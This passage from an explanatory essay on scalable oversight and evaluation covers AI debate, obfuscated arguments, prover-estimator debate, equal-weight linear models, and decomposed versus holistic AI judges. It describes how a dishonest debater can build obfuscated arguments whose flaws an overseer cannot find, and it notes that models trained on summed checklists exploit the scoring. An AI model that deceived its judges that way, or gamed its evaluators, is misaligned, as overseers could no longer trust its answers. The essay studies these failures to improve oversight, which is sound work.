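Splitting helped, but accuracy still fell steeply with each level. Two independent answers that are each right 22% of the time are both right only 5% of the time, so wrong sub-answers could account for most of the fall from the first level to the second. The examples in the recombination prompt also contain errors. One gives a function's value as 5 and then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation. The arithmetic would be easy for current models. A harder test would use questions where nobody knows in advance how to recombine the answers correctly, as with the transit designs.

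### Flaws that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can exploit the division of a question into steps, even when people can check those steps. Barnes and Christiano call the result an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither can feasibly identify the faulty step.

One simple example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and nobody is known to have found the factors of this one. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. If the debate proceeds by repeatedly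 choosing one range and splitting it, it will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will find nothing wrong.

Barnes and Christiano found that for every physics question they were studying, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument that they couldn't tell from an honest one. The debater repeatedly adds a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent sub-claims of this kind are all true is about 1 in 1,000, so the debater almost always has a false claim to build on, without knowing which one it is.

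Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In two examples, the debaters had worked out less than half of an honest argument and already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement about any basic claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

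An obfuscated argument resembles a 100-step proof in which exactly one step is false. Checking every step would find the false one, but there may be too many to check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of a computation that people can judge may be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to make it wrong.

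### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build on the idea of robustness. Alice, the prover, still divides a claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He states probabilities, and Alice has to show that one of them is wrong. Bob begins with a probability p that the main claim is true, and each round then goes as follows:

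1. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right.
2. She divides the current claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0). Alice gains the difference between this result and p if it is in the direction she named, and loses it if not.
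5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes p in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the computer's draw. The stakes rise each round, so a final judgment in Alice's favour can outweigh her earlier losses.

A fixed rule recombines the sub-claims in step 4. Bob gives probabilities for combinations of true and false sub-claims, so he can express how the sub-claims depend on one another, which he couldn't do with a separate probability for each. Suppose Alice presents ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give a 10% probability to each of the ten combinations with one false sub-claim. He can then consistently hold that each sub-claim is 90% likely to be true and that the main claim is certainly false.

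If Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low, a human judge will find it true nine times out of ten, and she gains 0.1. The other time it is false, and she loses 0.9. Ignoring the size of the stakes, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so she gets nothing from the obfuscation.

But Bob can give the same probabilities when all ten sub-claims are true. An honest Alice can then show only that his probability for one sub-claim is off by 0.1, although his probability for the main claim is off by 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that her argument is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε.

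When all ten sub-claims must be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the whole certainly wrong. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies would overturn this majority. If a randomly chosen quarter were always flawed, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of error and the claim would always fail, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

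With d the number of times Alice divides a claim, the main theorem gives two guarantees:

- If the argument is ρ-stable and Alice can answer every sub-question correctly, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, if she has stable arguments for her answers. The limit on a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability, so unstable arguments make the method less useful but shouldn't let false answers win.

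Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If each claim is split into ten sub-claims, five times in succession, an opponent who challenged sub-claims at random would find a single flaw in about one debate in 100,000. With ρ = 2, training would need roughly 2^5 = 32 debates to get a useful signal.

These results show only what is possible in theory. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains the factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. For ten sub-claims this factor is more than ten billion, so q has to be small. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. It therefore shows that a suitable strategy exists, but not that training will find it. The guarantees apply to average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. The original theorem's definition of stability contained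 an error, which three additional authors found and corrected in the 2026 version.

Alice must also be able to answer every sub-question, down to those that a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano doubt that even human experts can usually do this, since they can often be justifiably 90% confident in a conclusion without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. Mathematical proofs have the opposite problem. Each step can be checked, but a 100-step proof has a ρ of 100 if every step is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical sub-claims in a computer proof checker such as Lean, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

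## Judging the parts compared with judging the whole

A faulty combined score can still be more accurate than the opinion of someone who considers everything at once. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that statistical formulas usually predict outcomes such as students' grades better than experts do. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even crude formulas can predict better than experts.

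A linear model is a weighted sum of measurements. It is *proper* if a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes, and *improper* if the weights come from somewhere else, such as intuition or a decision to make them all equal. The statistician first puts the measurements on a common scale, so that a test marked out of 800 doesn't dominate a grade average out of 4.

At the University of Oregon, for example, an admissions committee rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and the faculty later rated the students who got in. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's. An equally weighted sum of each student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their college had a correlation of 0.48. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year.)

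The table gives correlations with the true outcome in five studies. For the second column, researchers fitted a weighted sum to each judge's own ratings and used it in place of the judge. The random weights always had the right sign.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Sum with the judge's weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
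| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and beat the best-fitting weights in three of the four available comparisons. In the first study, only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists did better than the equally weighted sum.

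Most of these correlations are low. A dean objected to replacing a committee with a formula that would raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4, saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula still explains four times as much of the variation, and that much of the rest may be due to chance and so unpredictable.

### Why a sum can beat an expert

Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing and recording the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival time.

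One reason is that judges are inconsistent. A committee member may give grades more weight in the morning than in the afternoon, and so rate identical applicants differently. A sum fitted to that member's ratings keeps the usual weights and removes the variation, which would explain why the second column of the table is higher than the first in every row. But random weights did about as well as the judges' own, so the judges' weights can't have been especially good.

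The exact weights often matter little if every measurement points in the right direction. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated. Best-fitting weights also fit chance patterns in the sample, so they may need 15 or 20 past cases per measurement before they beat equal weights on new cases. By that standard, a developer with 30 criteria would need 450 to 600 outputs of known quality. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman, who drew the same lesson from Dawes's work.

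The ellipses are the most surprising case, because their value consisted entirely of interactions. The experimenters gave each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, elongation and greyness. People repeatedly guessed the value and were then told the right answer, but they still did worse than the sum of i, j and k.

To see why the sum did so well, suppose that i, j and k vary independently, each with mean m and variance σ². If a, b and c are their deviations from the mean, then

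ij + jk + ik = 3m² + 2m(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ca).

The first term is constant, the second is a plain sum, and only the third contains interactions. The second has a variance of 12m²σ² and the third 3σ⁴, and they are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the plain sum and the true value is

√[4m² / (4m² + σ²)].

If the three attributes range evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is 0.96. If they range evenly from −1 to 1, their means are zero, and so is the correlation. More of one attribute then improves some ellipses and spoils others, as red wine improves a meat dinner and spoils a fish one. Dawes therefore recommends sums only where a higher score on each measurement predicts a better outcome regardless of the other scores.

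### When splitting a judgment helps

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. Splitting improved estimates of extreme and very uncertain quantities, but often made estimates of other quantities worse.

This would be expected if errors in the components accumulate. Suppose people are typically wrong by a factor of 2 about each of three components, and their errors are independent. The product of their three estimates is then typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 10, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

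In *Assessing the Merits and Faults of Holistic and Disaggregated Judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate colleges and job applicants, both overall and one attribute at a time. They report that the combined attribute ratings followed the facts about the colleges more closely than the overall ratings did. The combined ratings also agreed better with people's choices between pairs of colleges when there were 10 colleges to rate, but not when there were 60. Participants still preferred to give overall ratings.

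Splitting also lets different people judge the parts they know about. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and both sides of the resulting dispute argued for or against particular bullets. In a study that Dawes describes, two psychologists instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers named stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts scored each bullet on all three, and the psychologists weighted the scores equally. The winning bullet stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. However, the scores for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weighting gave two thirds of the weight to much the same consideration.

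Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, recommend scoring the parts first but basing the final decision on a judgment of the whole. For example, directors considering a takeover first list the few questions that matter most. People then score each question separately, from evidence, and nobody offers an overall opinion until every question has been scored. This keeps a good first impression of the target's management from influencing the estimate of its sales. The directors then discuss the scores and decide without a fixed formula, so they can take account of interactions between the parts, as can the person who combines the sub-answers in iterated amplification.

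The method grew out of interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. As he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the sum of the six scores predicted recruits' performance much better than the interviewers' earlier overall impressions. But the final overall score did just as well as the sum, so the earlier impressions may have failed mainly because interviewers formed them too soon.

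### What a list of criteria misses

Dawes found no study in which experts beat a formula *based on the same recorded measurements*. That condition matters because someone reading an essay may notice things that no measurement records.

D. Royce Sadler (2009), who studied grading in universities, argues in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* that markers' judgments of a whole essay regularly differ from their judgments on the separate criteria. An essay can strike a competent marker as brilliant without being outstanding on each criterion, or do well on every criterion and still be mediocre overall. Sometimes the quality that matters most in an essay is not on the list of criteria. Adding it helps with that essay, but the next one may raise another quality that isn't listed. Sadler proposes that markers judge the whole work first, then explain the grade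 by whichever criteria turned out to matter.

This argument is about lost information, and the medical checklists illustrate it well. They had no criterion against burying crucial advice, yet two AI judges that compared whole answers without any criteria preferred the untrained model. But Sadler's remedy depends on competent markers noticing the same things. If they notice different things, their grades will vary more and may not be more accurate.

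### Agreement and accuracy

The three AI judges that ranked models in Brazilian Portuguese agreed closely when they gave overall marks, and more closely when they used checklists. Malaquias Junior and colleagues report that only 7 of 16 ranks matched under overall marks, but the average rank correlation between the judges was 0.986, so most of the mismatches were between models ranked close together. With unfiltered checklists, the correlation was 0.998 and at least 14 ranks matched.

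The judges agreed much less on individual verdicts. All three gave the same verdict on 87.6% of the unfiltered criteria, and on 83.8% after filtering removed the easy ones. The rankings matched anyway because each rested on thousands of verdicts, whose errors largely averaged out. Filtering may also have helped the judges agree, because their own verdicts determined which criteria to drop.

Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* tests accuracy instead of agreement, and its result favours judging the whole. When judges compared outputs in pairs, the resulting order had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, while rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150. The pattern was the same for people and AI judges, and comparing outputs took people less than half as long as scoring them with rubrics. But some of the advantage may come from comparing outputs rather than from judging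 them whole, because a judge who sees two outputs side by side doesn't need a stable idea of what deserves a 7.

### Random error and bias

Judging parts tends to reduce random error, at the price of a bias from ignoring interactions. Suppose a judge scores ten parts of an output, each with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 points, and the errors are independent. The average of the ten scores then has an error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. If ignoring interactions adds a bias of 5 points, the total error is

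√(3.2² + 5²) ≈ 5.9.

A judge of the whole output who takes the interactions into account, but has a random error of 8 points, does worse. The ten scores win as long as the bias stays below about 7.3. (The bias has to differ between outputs to affect their ranking. If every score were 5 points too high, the order would not change.)

Optimization can raise the bias, because it favours outputs that the average overrates. Suppose a manufacturer could sell ellipses for the sum of i, j and k, and found greyness expensive to produce. An ellipse with scores of 1, 1 and 0 has a sum of 2 and a true value of 1. One with 0.6 on all three has a sum of only 1.8 but a true value of 1.08. The manufacturer would make the first kind, although the sum is an excellent guide to ellipses in general. Models trained on summed checklists did something similar. If the bias in the example rises to 20 points, the total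 error becomes

√(3.2² + 20²) ≈ 20.2,

and the judge of the whole wins easily. This assumes that the judge's own error stays at 8. Training against that judge would probably find its weaknesses too.

The example also assumes that the ten errors are independent. If every pair has a correlation of r, the squared error of the average is 10 + 90r instead of 10. With a bias of 5, the judge of the whole is more accurate once r exceeds about 0.32. One AI judge that scores all ten parts could easily reach that level, for instance if confident prose raises its scores throughout.

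Comparing ten judgments with one is also hardly fair. Averaging just two independent judgments of the whole would reduce the error to 8/√2, or about 5.7, slightly less than the error from the ten part scores.

### More criteria or more repetitions

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both adding criteria and repeating the same evaluation. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored pairs of trajectories, one successful and one failed, from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. With any one of three criteria, the judge gave the successful trajectory the higher score in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs. Averaging the scores for all three criteria raised this to 78.3%. Averaging 16 repetitions of the same evaluation raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%.

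Different criteria may help more than repetition because a judge that misreads a trajectory once is likely to misread it again in the same way. But the differences are small, and the sample had only 200 trajectories. The judge also had the whole trajectory for every criterion, so the experiment provides no evidence for scoring single steps.

Kwok and colleagues gained about as much by not rounding the judge's scores. An AI judge assigns a probability to each possible score and normally reports only the most likely one, which produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Their method instead averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Using 20 possible scores instead of one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. In one pair, both agents had made a database query faster, but only one had checked that the new query gave the same results on the original database. The judge's assessment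 mentioned this difference, but in hedged terms, and rounding can erase such a slight preference.

### Omissions and contradictions

Zhang (2026) found in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* that whether it is better to judge an answer in parts or as a whole depends on what is wrong with it. Judges compared answers with a reference answer and labelled each as supported, partly supported or unsupported. In TruthfulQA, the bad answers were common misconceptions that contradict the reference. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the bad answers were correct but left out half of the reference.

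Some judges split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. Others split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one. A third group did both, and a fourth judged the answer as a whole. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the right label.

| What the judge split | TruthfulQA (contradictions) | ASQA (omissions) | QAMPARI (omissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
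| The answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| Nothing | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| The reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% |

Splitting the answer did worst on omissions, because the list of parts contains nothing that the answer left out. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference. On contradictions, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as judging the whole for all four models tested, and significantly better for two.

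The judge did worse on ASQA when it split both texts than when it split only the reference, even though splitting both should have given it all the same information. The lists presumably contained the missing claims, but the judge gave them too little weight when it combined the information to choose a label.

These results favour splitting the reference partly because of how Zhang made the test. The complete answers were exact copies of the reference and the incomplete ones contained half of its items, so counting missing items was almost bound to work. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand, with a more lenient standard for completeness, judges that split the answer did slightly better than judges of the whole. On model-written answers, judges that split the reference called most of the supposedly complete ones incomplete. Neither kind of splitting helps if the fault lies in how true claims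 fit together. For the misleading accounts in MontageLie, judging the whole text worked better than checking claims.

### Judging research proposals

Judgments of the whole can be very poor when quality is hard to define. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. When two researchers independently scored the same two proposals, they agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

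The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When they were strongly confident afterwards, other researchers outside the discussion agreed with them 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues used the discussions to estimate why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23%, they had different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, or disagreed about how to combine them. An agreed formula could settle only this last kind of disagreement, and somebody would still think its weights were wrong.

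The final test contains 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with these choices 77% of the time, though other ways of selecting the pairs gave estimates from 70% to 82%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. The other models were close to chance.

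The models did poorly partly because they often gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, which the instructions said not to dwell on. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same one, although there were only 18 such pairs. The problem resembles one Dawes described. Comparing proposals side by side did not help much, since Fable 5 still reached 58% accuracy when it scored them one at a time.

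*TASTE* doesn't compare scoring the parts with scoring the whole, so it doesn't show that scoring the parts would work better. Its human scores also aren't purely judgments of the whole, because the researchers scored each proposal's goals and methods too, and their instructions suggested averaging those two scores unless one mattered more. A reader of *TASTE*'s online summary calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

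Models do much better at a related task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently they designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. A model in that test receives the results of each experiment before it designs the next, whereas a judge in TASTE has only the text of a proposal.
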